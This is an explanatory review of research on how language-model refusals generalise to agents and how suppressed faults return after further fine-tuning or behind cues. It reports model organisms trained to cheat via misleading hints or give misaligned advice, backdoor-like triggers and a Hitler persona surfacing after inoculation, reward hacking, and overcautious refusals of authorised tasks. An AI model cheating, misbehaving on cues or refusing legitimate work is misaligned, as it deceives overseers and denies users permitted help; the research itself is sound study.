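Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's failure rate with tools was more than twice Llama's. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the chat results. Command R's failure rate was low for the same reason that Claude led, which is that it rarely called tools. It called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

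The versions with tools also used different wording, which could account for part of the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) uses identical prompts and still reports substantially more violations when tools are available.

Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal. It was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The weakened signal explains only part of the gap between chat and tool use.

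One reason may be that safe behaviour is harder to generalise than the task itself. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents trained to imitate a safe teacher with agents trained to imitate a teacher that ignored safety. Both kinds learned their training tasks about equally well, but on new tasks the agents with the safe teacher copied it much less accurately than the others copied theirs. This happened with a simulated drone and with a language model handling customer records.

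A drone flight shows how training could cover some tasks and miss others. Two nearby destinations may have almost the same direct route, but if a danger zone lies in the way, the safe routes may go round opposite sides. A small change in the task then requires a large change in behaviour. Slutzky and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple class of control systems. In many cases, the best behaviour can change more for a given change in the task when the system must also withstand disturbances. Language models are far more complicated, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but it gives a reason to doubt that adding more training tasks will always be enough.

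Safety training on agent tasks can still help. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all 19 open models tested scored poorly on safety as agents. Models given safety training in the agent setting improved, and they kept the gains through later helpfulness training.

### How far refusal does generalise

Despite these failures, models also refuse harmful requests that they have not seen in training. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 256 safety examples, its rate of harmful responses to 330 separate requests fell from 6.2% to zero. The best models in Cisco's tests resisted nearly all of the single prompts. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and, among recent models, one of the lowest rates of refusing acceptable ones. No developer could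 have written out all of those requests in advance, so the models must have generalised well beyond their examples.

Most failures involve requests that someone has disguised, built up over a conversation or moved into a new setting. Refusal training in the best models usually works when a member of the public asks a plainly harmful question. That is a substantial benefit, because many of these people will not try again in a more elaborate way.

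Coverage does not always improve from one model to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did.

Newer models have become better at refusing harmful requests when they act as agents, but they also refuse legitimate work. Anthropic found that, in its coding product, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested models on actions that looked risky but were authorised, and on actions that looked routine but were forbidden. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions that looked routine, far more than might be expected from Cartagena and Teixeira's tests of older models. But it completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked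 risky.

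## Why suppressed behaviour can return after further training

Refusal training leaves gaps even in a model whose weights never change again, but most models are trained further. Developers do this to improve a model's reasoning or to suit a customer's work, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it too. Each round adjusts the same weights that refusal training changed, usually with data unrelated to the dangerous behaviour it was meant to stop.

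### Two faulty models and their patches

He and colleagues measured how well patches survive further training. They built two model organisms from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and repeated part of the work on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

One model cheats on multiple-choice questions by following misleading hints. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which included a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or fake grading code. Without a cue, it answers normally. The other model was trained on insecure code, following Betley and colleagues' method, and misbehaves without a cue. Across eight open-ended prompts, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned, including one that suggested expired medication to a bored user.

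Because the cheating depends on a known cue, the researchers could write a patch of 1,000 corrected examples aimed at that cue. For the broadly harmful model, they had to use 500 general safety examples instead.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, unlearning and two forms of reinforcement learning: group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and PEARL, their own variant of GRPO. GRPO samples several replies to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. The researchers judged each patch by how much it reduced the fault immediately, how much of the fault returned after further training, and how much general ability the model kept.

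The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, which started at 70.3%.

| Patch | Right after the patch | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 new cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The increases in the middle column are the worrying ones, because nothing in the reasoning data encouraged cheating, but they are small in absolute terms. The test had 200 questions, and the rate counts only those the model got right without a hint, so the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% is about five more questions in each of three runs. GPT-OSS-20B also followed hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, and none of these patched models returned to that level after the harmless training.

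Training a model on new cheating examples is a harsher test. It may bring back some of the old behaviour, but it would also teach any model to cheat. The insecure-code experiment helps to separate these effects. After training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the model patched by supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers 14.82% of the time, up from 3.83%. A model that had never been through the original bad training reached 26.52% after training on the same data. The patch had therefore left some lasting protection, and much of the apparent return may have been new learning.

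Further training on unrelated reasoning examples did not revive the insecure-code fault. In the model patched by supervised fine-tuning, the share of misaligned responses fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

Some patches appeared to work only because they had damaged the model. On Qwen3-4B, unlearning cut cheating to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions that came with hints. A developer who checked only the cheating rate would have chosen unlearning over every other method.

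### How PEARL works

PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) targets the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in shallow alignment, where ordinary RL rarely trains a model to recover from a bad start.

PEARL supplies the bad starts. Before training, the researchers collect cheating answers from the faulty model and cut them off at random points. For each question *x*, the model being trained then writes several continuations *y* from a clean start and several more from each cut-off answer *p*. In the cheating experiment, a continuation earns a reward *r* of +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage,

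A = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for continuations from the same start. It then adjusts the model to increase

J(θ) = E[ (π_θ(*y* | *x*, *p*) / π_old(*y* | *x*, *p*)) × A ] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a continuation, and π_old is the probability before the current update. Training makes a continuation more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, but the researchers removed it in the cheating experiment by setting β to zero. Training applies only to the continuation, so the model does not learn to produce the bad opening.

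Suppose the model writes four continuations from a clean start and all four are correct. Their rewards are identical, so the standard deviation σ is zero and the algorithm discards the group. Now suppose the model continues a cut-off cheating answer four times, and one continuation recovers while three go on to cheat. The mean reward μ is then −0.5 and σ is about 0.87, so the recovery gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each cheating continuation gets about −0.58.

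PEARL did best on the broadly harmful model. After training on the same 18,000 examples of insecure code, the model treated with PEARL gave misaligned answers 1.67% of the time, compared with 6.28% for the one treated with GRPO. PEARL generates up to three times as many continuations as ordinary GRPO, but GRPO still did worse with an equal number, so the extra continuations alone don't explain the difference.

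PEARL's advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed cheating better than PEARL after further training on 2,000 new cheating examples, probably because its training data targeted the cue so directly. After further training on the unrelated reasoning examples, the cheating rates were similar, at 4.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% for PEARL. GRPO that began with some supervised fine-tuning initially reduced cheating slightly more than PEARL, to 1.3% compared with 1.6%, but lowered accuracy by about nine points.

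PEARL also requires a stock of bad answers and an automatic judge that can recognise them. A developer who has just discovered a subtle fault may have neither. The stored answers came from a single faulty model, so they cover only the ways that model went wrong.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusal

Researchers had installed the fault in those experiments themselves. Harmless training can erode refusal, which developers want to keep, much faster. Guo and colleagues seriously damaged it with only 100 harmless examples.

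Ordinary fine-tuning data consists of requests and helpful answers. Training makes those answers more likely, and because no example calls for a refusal, the loss does not rise if the model stops refusing. A small change in the scores of the opening words can then have a large effect. Suppose a model begins 1% of its responses to harmful requests by complying, which is odds of 1 to 99. If training raises the score of a compliant opening by 3 relative to a refusal, the odds multiply by *e*³, or about 20, and the share rises to 17%. If the score rises by 5, the share is 60%.

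How much further training weakens a model's safeguards depends heavily on the content of the new data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on general questions with answers written by people, then repeated the training with the same questions and the model's own answers. The second version did far less damage, so the process of fine-tuning cannot be the main cause. The loss formula suggests that this is because a model already gives its own words a high probability, so training on them barely changes the weights, while unfamiliar content or style forces larger changes.

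Whether further training weakens a model's refusals depends on the direction of the weight changes as well as their size. *AsFT*, which proposes a safer way to fine-tune, draws a line between a model's weights before and after safety training. Changes along that line preserve refusals, but changes at right angles to it quickly destroy them. The paper calls this a "narrow safety basin". Training for an unrelated task does nothing to keep the weights inside it.

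Language also affects how much suppressed behaviour returns. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small models on each version and tested them with 440 harmful requests. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The same model hardly changed when trained and tested in English, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the problem. Before this training, models usually complied less often in the other languages than in English, so a smaller increase in those languages produces the same multiple.

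In other models, compliance fell instead. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training in most languages, but it also became less willing to answer harmless ones, which suggests that training damaged the model more generally. In five of the six models, English training moved the internal representation of harmful requests furthest, yet it often changed compliance least. This fits the idea that the direction in which the representation moves affects compliance more than the distance.

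### Whether a different training objective helps

If the ordinary loss doesn't protect refusals, a developer could use a training objective that does. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same data. One, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a term that favours preferred answers over rejected ones, which in this study included unsafe answers. Another adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, based on the KL divergence.

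The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and then tried five known jailbreaks. The choice of training objective made little difference up to about 50,000 tokens. Beyond 200,000, attacks succeeded increasingly often on models trained with plain supervised fine-tuning or DPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO kept the attack success rate to 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. Inoculation prompting adds instructions asking for a bad behaviour so that the model ties the behaviour to those instructions. With this method, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

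The paper concludes that the training objective becomes a main influence on safety when training is longer, but its averages only partly support this. Across all amounts of mathematics training, ORPO had the lowest attack rate, at 6.8%, but the KL penalty had the highest, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning. On legal questions, the rates for all six objectives were between 11.8% and 12.3%, and the differences were well within the margin of error.

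### How much of the loss is poor training

Researchers disagree about whether this damage is inherent to fine-tuning or results from how people do it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treat it as a trade-off and derive theoretical limits on how much developers can reduce it. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of it to poor training settings. By choosing a better learning rate (the size of each adjustment), batch size and number of steps, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful.

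They also kept a running average of the weights during training:

new average = *m* × old average + (1 − *m*) × latest weights.

When *m* is close to 1, the average moves slowly away from the original model, so a few bad training steps cannot move it far. This preserved safety better than existing methods that need extra safety data. However, the measurements relied on keyword matching, which can miss harmful answers that contain an apology.

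The multilingual study provides a check on this argument, because Hawkins and colleagues repeated some of their training with the weight changes scaled down to a quarter. Gemma-3-1B, which lost the most refusals, originally complied with 30.2% of harmful requests in English. Training on English examples raised that to 65.5% at the original setting and 44.1% at the gentler one. The gentler setting prevented more than half of the increase, but a developer who used it would still have released a noticeably less safe model.

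In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in the original study. Only two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

The researchers saved copies of the open models during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. In the other two, stopping early kept 75% and 87%. The researchers could not save copies of GPT-4o during training, but cutting its learning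 rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping takes little effort, but a developer has to know what to test for and when to stop. In two 40-step training runs of Qwen3-235B, the safe stopping point was step 24 in one and step 12 in the other, so a rule based on the first run would have failed in the second. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped model also behaved much like the fully trained one. Some of the misalignment may already have been present but appeared only when certain cues were in the prompt, as the next section discusses.

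### Restoring refusals cheaply

When prevention fails, the damaged model can be easy to repair. Guo and colleagues restored theirs with ten safety examples, and newer methods avoid retraining each damaged model separately.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) designed a patch for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own computers. Their algorithm alternately damages a copy of the model slightly, using a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, and trains a small set of extra weights to restore the copy's refusals. As with PEARL, the training covers many stages of damage. The company can then add the same weights to every customer's version.

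In tests on two models, TRACE raised the share of safe responses after harmful fine-tuning from 1–20% to 94–100%, while accuracy on the customers' tasks changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. An older method, SafeDelta, also restored refusals when customers mixed harmful data with mathematics problems, but it cut one model's accuracy on those problems from 40% to 2%. TRACE has not yet been tested against attackers who know about the patch and adapt to it, and its researchers left borderline requests to future work.

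The method in Han and Takahashi (2026), *Safety Direction Adapter*, requires no training. It takes a direction *v* in the original model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and changes a weight matrix *W* by

ΔW = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*).

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. If λ is 0.2, for example, that part grows by 20%. Extracting the direction takes a minute or two on one processor.

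Han and Takahashi also tested models that people had already fine-tuned and published. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, out of 100, than the official chat version. One of the eight was the base model behind the chat version, and without it the average loss was about 3.1 points. The models ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. On average, ordinary public fine-tuning reduced safety much less than fine-tuning did in the worst laboratory results.

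The patch raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. Four models related to Qwen3-1.7B had not become less safe on average, but they wrongly refused far more harmless requests than the original. Strengthening refusal in such models risks making them even less useful, and the tests showed a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness for them.

These repairs probably work so well because fine-tuning displaces refusal without erasing it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, 2026) likewise uses structure shared by the original and fine-tuned models to make harmful answers less likely while preserving the new skill. This is less reassuring for a developer trying to remove a bad behaviour, which training may also displace rather than erase.

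### How reliable the measurements are

Many of the differences between methods are only a few percentage points, which chance can produce. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models, changing details that shouldn't matter. In one case, the same model trained on the same data with the same settings complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the random seed. Human-written training data made the models less safe in every case. But a researcher who trained one model with each of two methods and found a five-point gap would have learned little about which method was better.

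The measured rate of misalignment can depend more on which model grades the answers than on the random seed. When He et al. had three other models grade the answers of their broadly harmful model after supervised fine-tuning, the share judged misaligned was 3.75%, 8.25% or 12.05%, depending on the grader. PEARL ranked ahead of the alternatives with all three graders, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single rate.

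Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian group as Fraser, trained models on tasks that call for a single letter or a yes or no. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they report that some of the models then gave one-letter replies to harmful requests as well. The automated judge marked many of these replies unsafe, even though they were no help to anyone. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen-3-8B's measured rate of harmful responses rose from 6.80% to 35.76%. Much of that increase probably came from replies that made no sense.

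On other tasks, the models wrote normally and the results were mixed. Training on mathematics problems cut Qwen-3-4B's rate of harmful responses from 27.01% to 8.46%. The same training made Llama-3.1-8B look safer on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that safety often worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, while Fraser's group found no such recovery. The measured effect of harmless fine-tuning can therefore depend on the model, the test and when training stops, so a study that covers only one of each is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

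### When to expect a return

The clearest danger is later training on data similar to the data that caused the fault, though the amount matters. In the cheating experiment, 500 bad examples raised the rate after supervised fine-tuning only from 5.9% to 7.5%, but 2,000 raised it to 35.5%. A company that lets customers upload their own training data should assume that some will upload enough to bring the fault back.

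The effect of further training on harmless data is harder to predict. Such training revived cheating slightly in one model and barely in another, and it did not revive the insecure-code fault. It has weakened refusal in many models, but most of that evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so it is weak evidence of how much refusal a leading model would lose.

A developer who controls the later training can avoid most of the damage by using gentler settings, including some refusals in the training data, and repeating the original safety tests afterwards in users' languages. If refusals have weakened, a small patch will probably restore them. A developer who releases an open model gives up that control. A business that fine-tunes a downloaded copy to answer customers' questions may test only whether the answers are good, and never discover that the model has stopped refusing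 dangerous requests.

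## How a fix can leave the behaviour in place behind a cue

Repeating the safety tests after each round of training catches a fault only if the test prompts bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They found that after each remedy, a cue resembling the training data could still bring out misalignment, which they call conditional misalignment.

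Each model took an ordinary test and a cued one. In the ordinary test, it answered each of eight open questions 100 times. The questions came from the original work on emergent misalignment and included how to make money quickly. The cued test changed the questions or the instructions around them to resemble the training data.

### Mixing good examples with bad ones

Bad examples usually make up a small part of a large training set, and developers sometimes add good data to dilute them further. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. Their cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

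| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary test | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The good data removed nearly all the misaligned answers on the ordinary test, even when it made up only a tenth of the mixture. It helped much less when the coding prompt was used. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with that prompt by less than three percentage points, and models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers.

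A subject can also act as a cue. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The other two questions they singled out reached 4.3% and 1.4%. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

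### Why training ties the behaviour to a cue

The loss that training reduces helps to explain these results. Suppose that 20% of the examples are bad, and consider only whether each reply is good or bad. A model that ignores the context can do no better than give bad replies a probability of 0.2 everywhere. Its average loss, using natural logarithms, is then

−0.2 × ln 0.2 − 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.50.

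If all the bad examples involve code and none of the good ones do, a model that gives bad replies only after code can bring this loss close to zero. With 5% bad examples, using the cue still lowers the loss, but by less, about 0.20. If every example is bad, a model that misbehaves everywhere also has a loss near zero, so limiting the bad replies to code does not lower it further. Adding good data therefore increases the gain from separating the two contexts.

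The training examples still do not determine how far the bad behaviour extends within its context. These are four patterns a model could learn from the mixture of code and conversation.

| Pattern | Fits the insecure code | Fits the good conversations | Answer to an open question in code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned everywhere | Yes | No | Misaligned |
| Aligned everywhere | No | Yes | Aligned |
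| Misaligned whenever the prompt looks like code | Yes | Yes | Misaligned |
| Insecure only when the user asks for a program | Yes | Yes | Aligned |

The last two patterns fit the training data equally well, and an ordinary test cannot tell them apart either. Only the cued test does.

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) describes this as a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but is not the one the developer wanted the model to learn. A prompt often contains a situation and a request. If a situation, such as a security problem, appears only in examples with bad answers, the model can learn to link bad answers with that situation, whatever the user requests.

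They tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and 20% as many generic good examples. The cue was one sentence about the user's situation, placed before an unrelated question. For example, a user might mention a legal problem and then ask about something other than law.

To break the link, they took such sentences from the training prompts and added them to copies of half the generic good examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. The copies replaced the other half, so the amount of training data stayed the same.

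| Subject of the bad advice | No good data, with cue | Generic good data, no cue | Generic good data, with cue | Good data carrying the context, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 63.4% | 1.9% | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Legal | 69.5% | 2.9% | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Medical | 75.3% | 5.6% | 58.2% | 12.8% |

Duplicating the good examples without adding a situation did not help. Adding sentences about everyday situations from unrelated conversations closed about three-quarters of the gap between plain duplicates and the full method. The model therefore seems to have relied on whether the prompt described any situation, as well as on the subject.

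The method stops bad behaviour from spreading, but it does not remove the behaviour that the bad examples taught. When users asked for advice on the subject of the bad training data, the model still gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time. To stop dangerous advice on that subject, a developer would need examples that correct the advice.

### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the fault late may train the finished model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary test. With the coding prompt, it still gave them 0.41% of the time, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o.

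The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, based on eight questions with 100 answers to each in three training runs. Most of the problem was in two of the questions. A tester who sampled only a few answers could easily miss it, but the later training removed far more of the cued behaviour than mixing did.

The order of training probably explains much of the difference. When good and bad examples are mixed, the bad ones keep making bad replies more likely after the cue until training ends. When the good examples come afterwards, the bad ones are no longer reinforcing the cued behaviour, and the good training can generalise to replies after the cue.

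Apparent recovery can also come from an accidental feature of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again as the training data changed.

Safety training can leave more of the behaviour in place when it covers only one way of using a model. In an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking (discussed in a later section), a model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

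### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting ties a bad behaviour to an instruction that asks for it. The developer adds the instruction to the training prompts, leaves the bad answers unchanged without adding good ones, and removes the instruction after training.

In a harmless test, researchers trained a model on answers that were both in a foreign language and entirely in capitals. They wanted it to learn the language but not the capitals, so they trained it with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses." Without the instruction, the model still used the foreign language but mostly stopped writing in capitals.

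The method works partly because a suitable instruction makes the training answer less surprising. Each training step adjusts a token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. Suppose the first word of a bad answer has a probability of 2% without the instruction and 70% with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − *p* from 0.98 to 0.30, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) supports this account with evidence that instructions worked only if they matched the unwanted behaviour in meaning.

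A difference between the training prompts and the test prompts can itself affect how a model behaves. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, can stop learned behaviour, including useful behaviour, from carrying over when that prompt is absent. They conclude that this effect accounts for some of the measured benefit of inoculation, though they could not determine how much.

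Inoculation can work very well on ordinary tests. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong version cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Inoculation also works in reinforcement learning, at least in a simple case. Two models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated in nearly every training attempt when the prompt included the inoculation instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed it. That is the intended result, but it also means the models had learned to cheat and still could when the instruction was present.

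Inoculation also has practical limits. The developer must know which behaviour to name before training. Anthropic reports that the method sometimes made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to prevent dangerous help.

### Where inoculation leaks

An early version of the idea used varied explanations instead of one fixed instruction. In the original work on emergent misalignment, a model trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the users in the training data said they needed the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they put the questions in a similar educational setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In the same test, GPT-4o gave only 0.3%, so the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model.

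In one experiment, researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The resulting models gave misaligned answers even under prompts that told them to be honest or to seek the truth. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did this. Misalignment under the malicious prompt would be less surprising, because that prompt instructs the model to behave badly.

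After inoculation, even an instruction that forbids a behaviour can trigger it. One training set contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, a model trained on this set identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten identified themselves as Hitler in at most 1% of their responses, and four of those never did. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

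These triggers were unreliable. Under one loosely related prompt, some of the inoculated models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time, although the models differed only in the random seed used in training. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every model, and only prompts very close to that instruction brought it back. A developer who tested one model with a few prompts could overestimate or underestimate how easily the persona returns.

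Similarity of wording only partly explains which prompts act as triggers. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, recorded the internal activity of inoculated models just before they replied. They then measured how closely the activity under each test prompt matched the average activity during inoculated training. In the smaller of their two models, misalignment averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. The ranking of prompts by internal similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with their ranking by misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity of the text. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

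For the habit of writing in capitals, internal similarity had a correlation of about 0.9 in both models, while text similarity had a slightly negative correlation. The opposite-meaning triggers may therefore work because a prohibition and a request on the same subject produce similar activity inside the network. Kwon and colleagues did not test this by changing the activity to see whether the behaviour changed, so the explanation remains unproven.

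### Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

Most of these experiments used off-policy training, in which a model learns from answers written by people or other models. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. Inoculation might leak less with on-policy training, because a model's own answers change its weights less than unfamiliar ones do.

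To test this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and another model, Qwen3-32B, write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. They trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and then gave it the eight open questions, which are not trivia. Under the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned after training on Qwen's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also removed the misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt and under one with the opposite meaning. The same method helped a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

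Including the model's reasoning in the training data reduced the leak further. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after ordinary off-policy training, and 3.1% of the time when the training answers included the reasoning that led to them. The reasoning may have helped because it gave a harmless explanation for each wrong answer, such as that the user had asked for one.

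However, the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers used a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed, so nearly four-fifths of the improvement came without any reasoning text. The format of the answers, or some other difference in how the model wrote them, may have mattered more than the reasoning.

### Making the trigger harder to reach

A developer can also reduce the leak by inoculating only some of the training data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) identified clean examples amounting to 5% of the total and repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and added the inoculation instruction to the rest. In all six of their experiments, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under prompts that did not request it. Bad examples in the clean set weakened the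 effect considerably, so a developer needs a reliable way to pick out clean ones.

This method still leaves the behaviour available to anyone who asks for it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on three newer models with 27 to 32 billion weights. When a user typed the inoculation instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the tests that gave a clear result.

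Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token, an artificial word that they trained to stand for the bad behaviour and deleted before release so that users could not type it. In one model trained with reckless sports advice, this cut misalignment under the English instruction from 32% to 0.1%. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment. An automated search with access to the weights also found prompts that brought back much of the bad behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

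Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to avoid creating a trigger. They trained a small set of extra weights to produce the bad behaviour, attached them while the model learned its new task, and then removed them. In three experiments where ordinary inoculation left surprising triggers, the simplest version of this method left none that they could find, but it also retained less of the behaviour they wanted the model to learn. An automated search for other triggers found none, though they call this weak evidence because no search can cover every prompt.

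### Accidental cues in deployed models

Researchers trained the models in these experiments on data chosen to cause problems. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for accidental cues in released models. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. If a chunk also has a distinctive vocabulary or format, the model can learn to link the behaviour with that feature.

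When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher", calling it dangerous and probably illegal. In both cases, something in the wording seems to have triggered a behaviour that would have been useful elsewhere.

The researchers found such cases with a program that combines features of prompts, scores the replies and concentrates on the combinations that cause failures. When it searched for refusals of harmless requests, all 75 of the final examples were failures for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a small version of Grok 4.1, compared with only 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the program looks for failures, these figures show how easily it could find them and are little guide to how often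 users met them. The models typically still failed tens of percent of the time when the researchers rephrased the prompts and repeated them, so the failures were not flukes of wording.

The companies do not publish their training data, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. About 250 of its training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as one in which the user asks when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 also rejected true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples reduced this error, and so did adding examples with true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

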